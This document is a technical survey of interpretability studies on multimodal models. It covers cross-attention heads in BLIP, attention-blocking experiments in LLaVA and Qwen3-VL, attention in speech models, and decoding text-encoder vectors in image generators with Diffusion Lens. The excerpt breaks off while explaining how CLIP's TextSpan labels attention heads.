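Guessing between two options should give 50% accuracy, so many of BLIP's errors on SVO-Probes presumably came from the strict scoring, which marked answers wrong for a different verb form or a capital letter. The BLIP experiments used 500 correctly answered questions per dataset, and the right option came first in half of them.

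With image pairs, restoring the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a large effect. With noise, only the last feed-forward layers mattered, as Palit and colleagues had found. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the new result partly because it matches the pattern from corrupted text and earlier findings about language models. Agreement with expectations is fairly weak support, but they also made a second set of pairs by having Stable Diffusion repaint part of a photograph. In one pair, it turned the sand under a seated man into a chair. These pairs gave nearly the same pattern. They are a useful check because a repainted photograph keeps most of the scene, while separate photographs of a puppy and a goat also differ in background, lighting and pose.

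### Three cross-attention heads

They then restored one cross-attention head at a time, at the token for the correct answer, and measured how much the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect answers changed. They called a head "universal" if its effect was consistently more than two standard deviations above the average across tasks. BLIP had three such heads.

| Head | Matters when the team corrupts | What its attention does |
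|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Image or text | Goes from the word to the matching object; for emotions, to the mouth |
| Layer 5, head 3 | Image | Avoids the object and goes to uninformative patches; for faces, avoids those patches instead |
| Layer 0, head 11 | Text | Avoids uninformative patches and spreads evenly over the rest |

The uninformative patches attract very high attention from most heads, much like the attention sinks in image generators.

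With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, about three heads would pass a threshold of two standard deviations on any one task even if the effects were normally distributed noise. The same heads would be very unlikely to pass on all three tasks by chance. But in all three tasks the model chooses between two options, so the heads might partly help it handle that format. Captioning would be a useful further test.

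The evidence for the roles is weaker than the evidence that the heads matter. Restoring a head changes the answer, which is causal evidence, but the roles are based only on looking at attention maps. To test whether head 0 in layer 3 finds objects, one could block its attention to only the puppy's patches and check whether BLIP stops answering "puppy". Blocking its attention to an equal number of grass patches would be the control.

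In LLaVA, which has no cross-attention, restoring single heads at the answer option changed the scores by at most 0.016, but restoring them at the label "Assistant", just before the reply, changed them by up to 0.4. The universal heads that mattered for both image and text all steered attention away from uninformative patches, and none linked words to objects. Golovanesky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads ground words in the image and LLaVA's self-attention heads don't. This is a lot to infer from one model of each kind, especially since the two also differ in size and training.

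### Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision

BLIP is small by current standards, and its question encoder was built to process images. Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision instead add cross-attention layers to an existing language model. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues listed mechanistic analysis of cross-attention in text-generating models as an open problem, and very little has appeared since. Nobody seems to have tested individual cross-attention heads in Flamingo or Llama 3.2 Vision as NOTICE did in BLIP.

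The original *Flamingo* (2022) paper measured the gates that control how much each inserted layer contributes. In a version with 24 language-model layers, the gates started at zero and quickly grew at every depth, reaching larger values in later layers, so all the inserted layers appear to use the image. But the paper warns that a larger gate doesn't necessarily mean a larger contribution, because the vectors it multiplies may also change in size with depth.

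Llama 3.2 Vision has eight cross-attention layers among its 40. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, examined their attention weights in the 11-billion-parameter model. A small share of the image tokens drew most of the attention, and these were largely the same tokens for every word of the text and in every cross-attention layer. To save memory, they kept only the tokens that at least one head in the first of these layers ranked highly. They compared this with keeping a random half and with keeping every second token:

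| Image tokens kept | SEED-Bench | MME | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1,686 | 88.3 |
| Most attended (41% to 49%) | 71.4 | 1,669 | 88.3 |
| Every second token | 71.8 | 1,628 | 85.9 |
| Random half | 67.0 | 1,537 | 83.2 |

Attention is a decent guide to which tokens the model can do without, although keeping every second token works nearly as well. The uniformity across words is a problem for interpretation, because if the map for "dog" looks like the map for "the", it gives little information about dogs. It would make sense to subtract the average map over all words before interpreting any one map. However, Lee and colleagues summed attention across heads, so a single head could still distinguish words, as BLIP's object-finding head does.

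One causal study, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), does include Llama 3.2 Vision. The researchers asked five models whether an absent but plausible object was in the picture. They added noise to the image tokens, restored one attention or feed-forward layer at a time, and compared the effects on questions the model got right and questions where it reported the absent object. In Llama, a cross-attention layer had the effect most characteristic of correct answers (a difference of 0.91 standard deviations). Liu and colleagues treat this result mainly as a check that their method works. It doesn't measure how much visual information each of the eight cross-attention layers supplies, and they used the kind of noise that NOTICE was designed to avoid.

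### Blocking attention in LLaVA

When a model has no cross-attention layers, researchers have to find by experiment where visual information enters the text. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) masked attention between groups of tokens in four LLaVA models, such as from the question to the image, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. They then measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer, so that a fall from 0.80 to 0.32, for example, would be a change of −60%.

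They used about 5,500 questions of six types, from "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" to "What is common to the bike and the dog?", and analysed only those the model answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers, information moved in three steps:

1. *Image to question, early.* Blocking this route in roughly the first five layers lowered the probability by about 60% on average.
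2. *Image to question again, around layer 10.* Blocking it here caused a second drop, of about 21% for four of the question types and less for the two that involve comparison or logic.
3. *Question to answer position, in the middle layers.* Blocking this lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Preventing the answer position from reading the image directly made little difference.

The image tokens seemed to supply different information in the first two steps. Zhang and colleagues separated the patches that overlapped objects in the question from the rest. Blocking the rest caused most of the early drop, while blocking the overlapping patches caused most of the later drop. The early result could partly reflect the number of patches blocked, since the other patches usually cover more of the image. The number of patches can't explain the later result, because the smaller group had the larger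 effect.

Using the logit lens, they also found that the answer appeared at the last position soon after the second step, about halfway through the network. It was in lower case at first, and later layers capitalized it.

*ViCA* (2026), a study on making such models faster, is consistent with this account. Masking all attention from text to image reduced performance on nine benchmarks by 53.8%. Keeping that attention in only eight layers (0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14) limited the loss to 6.5%.

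These results complicate NOTICE's claim that LLaVA's self-attention doesn't ground words in the image. The question tokens evidently take information from the relevant objects, but this transfer may be spread across many heads and words. Restoring one head at one word would then change very little, whereas blocking every head in nine layers would change a lot.

### The route a model uses and the route it could use

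In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) question whether blocking a route from image to answer reveals how a model normally works. If the model has two routes, blocking one may make it use the other.

The researchers ran the same question with two different pictures and copied the question tokens' vectors from one run into the other at every layer. The image tokens and question tokens then supported different answers, and the output showed which set the model relied on. In a separate test, they blocked attention. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs are below, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

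| Task | Answers that followed the question tokens | Accuracy change when the answer position can't read the image | Accuracy change when the question can't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relate two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locate an object | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model nearly always followed the image tokens when naming an object. Yet blocking the direct route from the image to the answer did not make its answers worse, because the question tokens contained the same information. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with noise and supplied only the question tokens' vectors from the run with the original photograph, the model still named 82% of the objects correctly.

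The route also depended on the data and the prompt. With simple drawn shapes, the model located objects entirely from the image tokens. When the prompt listed possible answers, the model relied more on the question tokens to name objects. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found such a consistent route through the question, since three of their six question types included the answer options.

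Blocking attention shows whether a model can work without a particular route, but swapping between two valid inputs is better evidence of the route it normally uses. The object-naming result on photographs comes from only 61 pairs, but drawn shapes gave the same result, and the main findings also held in other models, including LLaVA-1.5.

### What a separate layer isolates

Llama 3.2 Vision receives visual information only through its eight cross-attention layers, so blocking all of them cuts off the image completely, while blocking one tests that layer's contribution. The image vectors stay the same from layer to layer, so any difference between two of these layers comes from the language model.

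The information is no easier to trace after it enters the model. Once a cross-attention layer has written something about the dog into the vector for "animal", ordinary self-attention can carry it to any later word. *Unveiling Effective In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning* (2025) tried to compare how much each generated word drew on the image and on example captions in OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two Flamingo-type models. Because the image content had already moved into the text tokens, it had to estimate the image's influence by running the model with and without the image. Similarly, examining the eight cross-attention layers in Llama doesn't show whether the answer position takes information directly from the image or relies on the question, so the test by Salazar and colleagues would be just as informative there.

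The advantage also depends on the image vectors staying fixed. *VISion On Request* (2026) describes a more efficient design that adds a few self-attention layers to refine the image vectors, so later cross-attention layers read different vectors than earlier layers do.

A separate layer also doesn't show what part of the input a vector represents, because the encoder has already mixed information between positions. The vector for a patch of grass may contain information about the dog beside it. Research on speech has measured how much this mixing matters.

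### Speech recognition and translation

Encoder-decoder speech models turn a recording into a sequence of vectors, which the decoder reads through cross-attention as it writes the text. Developers often use the attention weights to work out when each word occurs in the recording. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weights show which parts of the sound the model relied on.

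Their reference was a saliency map, made by silencing random parts of the recording's spectrogram 20,000 times and measuring how much the model's prediction for each word changed. They made a second map by doing the same to the encoder's output vectors, which cross-attention reads. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each map and the attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers.

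| Task | Model | Correlation with saliency of the recording | Correlation with saliency of the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| English recognition | Base | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| | Small | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| | Large | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Italian recognition | Small | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| | Large | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| English to Italian | Small | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| | Large | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Italian to English | Small | 0.49 | 0.52 |
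| | Large | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The base model handles only English recognition, and the "small" model is nearly four times as large. In every row the second correlation is higher, by 0.03 to 0.18. We would expect this if the encoder mixes information between moments, because attention to one vector can then draw on sound from another time.

Papi and colleagues read these correlations as shares, which is where the "half" in their title comes from. They write that attention accounts for 49% to 63% of the input's relevance, and for 52% to 75% at the encoder's output. But the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is about 24% to 40% for the input and 27% to 57% for the encoder's output. By that measure, attention explains less than half in most cases.

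The saliency maps are imperfect too, so they may account for some of the mismatch. A separate test doesn't rely on the correlation. It deletes moments in order of importance, as ranked by each method, and measures how fast the transcription deteriorates. On the base model, attention scored 41.2 and the saliency map 52.9 when both ranked only moments in time. The full saliency map, which also separates frequencies, scored 91.3. The test slightly favours saliency because the saliency method also works by silencing parts of the input.

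Attention does have one large advantage, because the model already computes it while transcribing. The saliency maps took about 27 hours for the base model and six to eight days for the large one. Averaging across heads makes attention a better substitute for the maps. In the base model, the best single head had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.59 for the average of all eight heads in the last layer. The correlation for the first layer was only 0.11.

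### How robot-control models use instructions

Robot-control models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The October 2026 study *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares two of them, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. In both, a vision-language model processes the images and instruction, and a second network generates the movement. In GR00T N1.7, the second network receives information from the first through cross-attention, and it attends to the instruction's tokens only in every fourth layer. In π0.5, the two networks use joint attention.

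The study took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household-style tasks and changed the instruction in five ways. It substituted a synonym or a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed the direction ("right" for "left"), named an object that wasn't in the scene, or removed the instruction. It then estimated how much each layer contributed to the change in the predicted movement.

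Reversing directions or removing the instruction strongly affected both models, but naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym for an object that was present. This is probably because both models had been fine-tuned on these tasks, so the scene alone may often have been enough to identify the object.

The language effects in GR00T were concentrated in the early layers and rose and fell in a regular pattern that matched the spacing of its cross-attention layers. In π0.5 they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. GR00T's separate cross-attention layers may explain the difference, but the study presents this only as a hypothesis because the models differ in many other ways. The peaks for reversed directions in GR00T were at layers 3, 5 and 7, although the instruction enters at layers 0, 4, 8 and so on,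 so the largest effect can appear outside the layers where the instruction enters.

Most of these estimates come from *attribution patching*, a shortcut that replaces a separate run for every layer with one calculation:

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the error

The shortcut assumes that the error changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. The study checked the shortcut against real transplants in selected layers. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the shortcut predicted the largest positive effect, but the transplants gave a negative one. The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are therefore reliable only where the study ran the transplants.

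GR00T's cross-attention also can't fully isolate the instruction from the images, because the vision-language model combines them before the second network reads them. A vector at the position of "left" may therefore also describe the scene. The study compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a large error after swapping "left" for "right" shows that the word affects the movement, but not that the robot would go right. Testing that would require letting the robot carry out the changed instruction.

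## Reading what the text encoder passes to the image generator

Image generators have a problem similar to GR00T N1.7's. The text encoder mixes the words of a prompt before the denoiser receives them, so the vector labelled "dog" may include information from other words or lack some of the information about the dog. Researchers can check this fairly directly, because the denoiser turns text vectors into pictures.

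### Diffusion Lens

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, used the denoiser to draw what the text encoder had computed partway through. The method resembles the logit lens, with the denoiser in place of the output vocabulary. Normally, the encoder's last layer produces a vector for every token, a final normalisation step (ln_f) rescales the vectors, and the denoiser (Diff) generates an image from them. Diffusion Lens takes the vectors hˡ from an earlier layer l, skips the remaining layers and applies the same final normalisation:

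I = Diff(ln_f(hˡ))

It needs no training and no extra network.

Toker and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder is a 24-layer CLIP model, and DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5-XXL. They drew every fourth layer with four random seeds. Ten annotators and GPT-4V then answered about 66,600 questions, such as whether a given object was in the picture. In DeepFloyd, simple prompts came out right at earlier layers than complex ones:

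| Prompt | Example | Layers where correct images emerged |
|---|---|---|
| One object | "a dog" | 4–16 |
| One coloured object | "a red dog" | 16–20 |
| Two coloured objects | "a red dog and a white cat" | 20–24 |

Pictures generated from early layers often contained the right things in the wrong arrangement. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts".

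With T5, both colours tended to appear before both objects, while with CLIP the objects tended to appear first. In captions with two nouns, one grammatically dependent on the other, the order in T5 tended to follow grammar. The noun higher in the sentence structure appeared at an earlier layer in about 51% of cases and the other noun in about 35%, regardless of word order. The order in CLIP tended to follow word order, with the first noun appearing earlier in 55% to 58% of cases and the second in 24% to 28%. Toker and colleagues suggest that T5's training on language made it more sensitive to syntax. CLIP's one-way attention may explain its result more simply, since nothing later in the prompt can change the first noun's vector.

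Rarer subjects took more layers to appear. With T5, common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8, while less common ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared near the top. T5's pictures first showed some animal, then the right kind of animal, and finally the right species. With CLIP, the first recognisable picture was usually already close to the final one. For 30 celebrities, the pictures showed a human figure first and a recognisable face only in the final layers.

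Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually across its layers. Causal tracing had pointed to a single layer, the first attention layer of CLIP's text encoder, but that test is biased toward early layers, so the two results are compatible.

These findings cover only prompts for which every image generated from the last layer was correct. This selection guarantees a perfect score at the last layer, so the curves would rise at the end even if the layers just before it were equally good.

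The lens can also help diagnose failures. Given "A black bird and a green bear", DeepFloyd drew a black bear at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. Given "A green cat and a blue rocket", it drew each correctly at some layer but never both in the same image. Among failed prompts about relations or a single coloured object, about 80% had produced a correct image at an earlier layer. Having six earlier layers to choose from in DeepFloyd makes a high figure easier to reach. If each had an independent 25% chance of a correct image, at least one would be correct about 82% of the time.

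### What the denoiser is able to draw

The main objection to Diffusion Lens is that developers train the denoiser only on the encoder's final output. If the denoiser fails to draw a dik-dik from layer 12, the vectors may lack the animal or represent it in a form the denoiser can't use. The denoiser has also trained on far more pictures of kangaroos than of dik-diks, so it may be able to draw a kangaroo from a much rougher vector. This difference in training could partly explain why rare animals appear only in images from later layers.

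Applying the final normalisation partly addresses this. Without it, the images were meaningless. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 100 prompts, normalisation reduced the distance between the distributions of intermediate and final values from 0.20 to 0.05. But this distance compares only the overall spread of the values, so two sets of vectors could match on it and still point in quite different directions.

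A more direct control is to train a separate denoiser for each layer, so that no input is unfamiliar. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this with four layers of the language model Mistral-7B in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They scored how well the images matched 1,600 prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. Layer 0 scored 0.375, layer 15 scored 0.725, layer 32 scored 0.710 and the last layer, 33, scored 0.675. So the earliest vectors do guide image generation poorly, even when the denoiser is trained only on them. However, Mistral is neither CLIP nor T5, and four layers are too few to show at which layer relations or rare animals become available. The same experiment on the middle layers of T5 would test the claims of Toker and colleagues much better.

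The denoiser may also make the opposite error and draw something clear from a vector it can't interpret. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied Diffusion Lens to the CLIP image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, a generator that can draw from image embeddings. When they decoded the residual stream, the pictures began to resemble the input at about layer 30 of 48. When they decoded the output of single attention heads, many heads gave similar pictures unrelated to the input. They got more useful pictures by amplifying one head's contribution 100-fold and holding all later components at the values they had for a noise image. Removing a head tended to change the encoder's output more if the picture produced this way resembled the input.

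A picture that matches the prompt is good evidence that the layer contains the concept, because the denoiser gets no other information about the prompt. A missing or strange picture is much weaker evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

### Padding tokens

Diffusion Lens decodes all the tokens together, so a picture of a cow doesn't show which token encoded the cow. Later work instead removes tokens from the encoder's final output.

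Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, began with the tokens that ought to hold nothing. Software pads every prompt to a fixed length, 77 tokens in Stable Diffusion XL and 512 in FLUX. Language models normally mask padding, but image generators often process it like any other text. The test has three steps:

1. Encode the full prompt, and separately encode a prompt made only of padding.
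2. Keep the vectors of the prompt's words and replace its padding with the "clean" padding from the second prompt. Alternatively, keep the padding and replace the words.
3. Generate images from the mixture and compare them with the normal ones.

The researchers used 500 prompts with ten seeds each. The table shows the kernel inception distance, which measures how far the new images as a group were from the normal ones (lower is closer).

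| Model | Text encoder | Words only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained with the denoiser | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Fine-tuned with the denoiser | 7.37 | 0.48 |

When developers left the text encoder unchanged, its padding contained almost nothing useful. When they trained it along with the denoiser, its padding came to contain useful content, and in LLaMA-UNet the padding alone produced more normal images than the words alone. Most of that content was in the padding closest to the prompt. Scaling down the fine-tuning reduced the number of padding tokens with content, which is good evidence that the training put it there.

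Padding tokens that carry no information at first can still gain it during denoising if the denoiser uses joint attention. To test this in FLUX, the researchers repeated the replacement before every attention block at every denoising step. Images from padding alone had a CLIP similarity of 0.22 to the prompt, compared with 0.10 for clean padding and 0.33 for the full text. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cozy living room, the padding produced a cozy style but not the scene described. Images from the words alone also scored 0.33, though some visual details changed. So FLUX seems to use the padding mainly for appearance, and can match the prompt without it.

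CLIP encoders can also put information in the marker at the end of the text. When everything except this marker was replaced, images from Stable Diffusion 2 still had a similarity to the prompt of 0.31, compared with 0.33 normally. This is unsurprising, since CLIP's training uses the marker as the embedding of the whole text.

### Where a word's meaning sits

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, used the same replacement on the words themselves. If hᵢ is the encoder's output for token i of the prompt, pᵢ is the output for padding in that position, and S is the set of tokens under study, the denoiser receives

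t̃ᵢ = hᵢ if i is in S, and pᵢ otherwise

T5 splits "pelican" into the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an". Kaplan and colleagues generated an image from each token's vector, and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican. They call such a token *representative*.

They tested 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives from 1,053 prompts, mainly in the fast "Schnell" version of FLUX. A vision-language model judged the images and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on this task. In 89% of cases, at least one token could produce the item on its own, and usually only one or two could. In multi-token items, 52% of the tokens were not representative.

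The other tokens were mostly unnecessary. Across 339 prompts, removing them reduced the share of failed images from 16.5% to 13.0%. The net gain is only about 12 prompts, but very few successful prompts got worse, so the improvement is probably not just variation between runs. Removing the same number of tokens at random would show whether it matters which ones are removed. A linear classifier could also predict from a token's vector whether it was redundant, with 83% accuracy, so a user wouldn't have to generate an image for every token to find the redundant ones.

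Encoders with one-way attention behave differently. In SANA, whose encoder is the language model Gemma, the representative token was typically the last token of an item, the only one that can draw on all the others. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, 55% of items had no representative token, partly because the test replaces the end marker along with everything else. The end marker alone produced an image matching the prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full prompt.

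Kaplan and colleagues had a second way to decode T5's vectors, which bears on the objection to Diffusion Lens. When no token could produce an item, they used T5's own text decoder to generate a description from the item's vectors. The description was accurate in 67% of these cases. For "tuba", it correctly described an instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece. In such cases the encoder had represented the concept but the denoiser couldn't draw it, so a blank or wrong picture often doesn't show everything a text vector contains.

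### Leakage between words

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether one item's vectors contain another item by comparing two images. They generated the first from the item's vectors within the full prompt and the second from the item encoded alone. If another item from the prompt appeared only in the first image, they counted this as information flow. This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs (11%). In "a green dog", for example, the image generated from only the "dog" token showed no green. The rate was higher in SANA, at 17%.

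The 11% is better understood as the share of pairs with influence strong enough to see in the generated picture. It need not contradict the finding that some colours could be identified from the attention map for "car" in Stable Diffusion, because the encoders differ and the tests differ in sensitivity. A classifier can detect a trace of "orange" too faint to show in a picture.

Some of this influence is useful, but it can also give a word the wrong meaning. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produces a pool table. In "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the zebra becomes a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts whose meaning was clear to people but not to the model. In 93% of cases, the item's vectors already had the wrong meaning, but encoding the item alone gave the right one, so the error came from the text encoder.

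The repair is therefore to encode "standing zebra" alone and replace the phrase's original vectors in the full prompt with the new ones. The table compares this with a method that restricts each item to its own region of the image.

| Model | Wrong meaning before | With separate regions | With replaced vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |

The first column is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose these prompts for having failed. The method also requires knowing which word caused the failure. When a word is truly ambiguous, the user can choose its meaning. Replacing "crane" with the vector for either the bird or the machine produced the desired meaning in 95% of cases.

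Newer models still have the problem to some extent. On the same 110 prompts, the closed model Nano Banana drew the wrong meaning in 26% of cases, counting only errors that swapping the misleading word fixed. That figure was 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one.

### Adding an early layer back

Since early layers can contain something the final output lacks, Won and colleagues tried giving the denoiser both. They add the normalised output c_h of the encoder's first block to the final output c_f:

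c̃ = c_f + λc_h

with λ set to 0.2. They do this only for the first denoising steps, until changes in the predicted image stop accelerating, and then return to c_f.

They tested it on 504 prompts that contradict the appearance of famous things, such as "Octagon-shaped Earth" and "Knitted Mona Lisa". A score for how well the image matched the prompt rose from 0.625 to 0.707 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.596 to 0.621 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The largest gain in a category was 19.1 points out of 100. On two sets of more general prompts, the score barely changed (0.866 to 0.871, and 0.744 to 0.748).

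Won and colleagues justify the method with the data processing inequality. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so later layers can lose information about the prompt but can't add any. This is true, but it doesn't show that the denoiser can use what the early layers contain. By the same argument, the raw text is at least as informative as any layer, yet the denoiser can't use it.

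Their comparisons also leave some doubt about why the method works. In the category with the largest gain, the method raised the score from 0.525 to 0.716, but four other ways of using the first block's output also raised it, to between 0.617 and 0.658. Two of those four kept complementary parts of the output. If such different vectors all help, some of the benefit may come from preventing the model from settling too early on its usual picture of the Earth. Adding a random vector of the same size would test this.

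### Text tokens that absorb a reference image

*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* applies the idea of Diffusion Lens inside FLUX.2, a joint-attention editor whose input includes a reference image, an instruction and the noisy image. The researchers run a normal edit and save the text vectors after the eighth block. They then generate a new image with an empty prompt and no reference, using the saved vectors as the text input. Anything in the new image that resembles the reference must have come through those vectors.

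The instructions never named the property being studied. A typical instruction was to draw an object "in this color", with the colour shown only in the reference image. The researchers also blocked attention to the reference image, and copied text vectors between edits that had the same instruction but different reference images. They used a vision-language model to evaluate the results.

| Test | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
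|---|---|---|---|
| Property visible through the lens | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Property lost when text can't read the reference | 86% | 97% | 46% |
| Property lost when the image can't read the reference | 13% | 16% | 77% |
| Property transferred by copying all text vectors | 92% | 88% | 0.7% |
| Property transferred by copying padding only | 85% | 82% | 0% |
| Property transferred by copying instruction words only | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

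Colour and style reach the output mainly through the text tokens, specifically the padding, while a person's identity doesn't. The lens's 0% for identity could have occurred because the denoiser couldn't process vectors from the wrong layer. The copying test avoids this problem by putting the vectors back into the layer they came from, and it gives nearly the same result.

According to the paper, identity bypasses the text tokens, and blocking the text route barely changes it. That is hard to reconcile with the 46% of cases in which identity was lost. The text may help determine which parts of the reference the model preserves, without containing the face itself.

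A decoder can also be trained to answer questions in words. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained one to read the image tokens of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They compressed these vectors into 64 tokens, inserted them into Llama-3.1-8B, and trained it on about 2.5 million questions about the finished images, such as what colour a letter would be. At step 6 of 28, the decoder answered much more accurately than a vision-language model that saw the half-formed picture. Its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the vectors or swapped them between questions, so it wasn't just guessing from the question. The decoder could read layout and lighting early, and its answers about textures, clothing and colours improved later.

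Training the decoder avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the decoder can learn to infer details that the vectors don't encode. For example, if the vectors indicate a beach at noon, "blue" is a good guess for the color of the sky, even if the vectors don't encode that color.

### Language models as text encoders

Most of these experiments used CLIP or T5. *Semantic Routing* (2026) reports that newer generators use large language models instead and usually take their vectors from a single layer, most often the second to last.

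How to interpret the layers depends on the encoder. In T5, later layers seem to build on earlier ones, so it makes sense to look for the layer where a concept is complete. In a language model such as Mistral, the last layers specialise in predicting the next word, which may be why layer 15 gave better images than layer 33. With such an encoder, a concept may fade from the lens in the last layers even if the encoder processed the prompt correctly.

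Some generators may have no single final layer to compare with. Wang and colleagues got their best results by normalising the output of every layer and averaging them, which *GRAN-TED* (2025) writes as

c = (1/N) Σᵢ LayerNorm(hᵢ)

where N is the number of layers. This raised Mistral's score from 0.675 to 0.769, while T5's went only from 0.741 to 0.747. Normalising first matters because otherwise the layers with the largest values dominate (a plain average scored 0.731). A denoiser trained on such an average receives every layer directly, so giving it one layer alone is an unfamiliar input even if that layer is the last. A better test might be to leave one layer out of the average and see what disappears from the picture.

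Interpreting individual tokens also takes more care. In most language models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so an item's last token is the natural place to look for its meaning, and words late in the prompt are more exposed to leakage from earlier ones. The software may add chat-template tokens, which have to be counted separately from the user's words.

A vision-language model also mixes in the source image before the denoiser starts. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) describes how Qwen-Image-Edit passes the source image and the instruction together through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL, then gives the final layer's output to the denoiser. The text vectors can therefore describe the source image from the first denoising step. The denoiser also receives the image by a separate route that preserves its exact appearance. The FLUX.2 experiment looks for the block where the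 text vectors absorb the source image, so it would start too late for Qwen-Image-Edit. To find that point, researchers would have to block attention or swap images inside the vision-language model, as others have done with LLaVA and Qwen3-VL.

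## Naming attention heads and neurons in CLIP with text

Diffusion Lens turns text vectors into pictures, while CLIP lets researchers describe the inside of an image encoder in words, because it is trained to place images and texts in the same space. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP's highest layers contained neurons that respond to geographical regions, facial expressions and famous people, but finding such neurons by hand takes a lot of work. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a way to label attention heads automatically.

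### Splitting an image embedding into a sum

The method applies to versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). Besides the image patches, the encoder processes an extra *class token*, and a matrix P projects this token's final vector into the shared embedding space. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum. Multiplying a sum by P is the same as multiplying each term by P and then adding, which gives

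M(I) = P z⁰ + Σ_l P a_l + Σ_l P m_l

Here z⁰ is the class token's starting vector. The attention part of layer l adds a_l to it, and the feed-forward part adds m_l.

The attention terms can be split further. Each head gives the class token a weighted sum over positions in the image, so position i contributes

c_{i,l,h} = P α_{i,l,h} W_{l,h} z_i

where α is the attention weight that the class token gives to position i, W combines the head's value and output matrices, and z_i is the position's vector as it enters the layer. One complication is that many versions of CLIP normalise the final vector before applying P, and normalisation isn't linear. The researchers record the scaling factor for each image and include it in P, so the terms still add up.

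Each contribution has the same number of dimensions as a text embedding, and its dot product with a text is its share of the match between that text and the image. For example, suppose a photograph shows a land bird in front of a lake, and the text is "a waterbird". With two heads and two positions, the shares might be:

| | Lake patch | Bird patch | Total for head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
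| Head 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Total for position | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Each row total is one head's contribution, and the column totals form a heat map. In this case, most of the mistaken match comes from the lake, mainly through head 1.

### The last four attention layers

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images. This removes the term's image-specific information while keeping its typical value. They tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on ImageNet classification.

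Replacing all the feed-forward terms at once lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in the base model (ViT-B-16), from 75.3% to 74.1% in the large one (ViT-L-14) and from 78.0% to 76.3% in the largest (ViT-H-14). When the attention terms were replaced cumulatively, starting with the first layer, accuracy hardly changed until the last four layers, where it fell sharply. In the large model, this left only the 64 heads in those layers to label.

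The ablation removes only a component's *direct* effect, which is what it adds directly to the final vector. Early layers still run and later layers still receive their output, so these results don't show that the model could work without the early layers.

### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan is an algorithm that looks for a few texts that explain most of the variation in a head's output:

1. Run many images through CLIP and record the head's contribution c to each, summed over positions.
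2. Embed a large pool of candidate texts and project them onto the space that the head's outputs span.
3. Take the dot product of every text with every output. Choose the text r whose dot products have the highest variance across the images.
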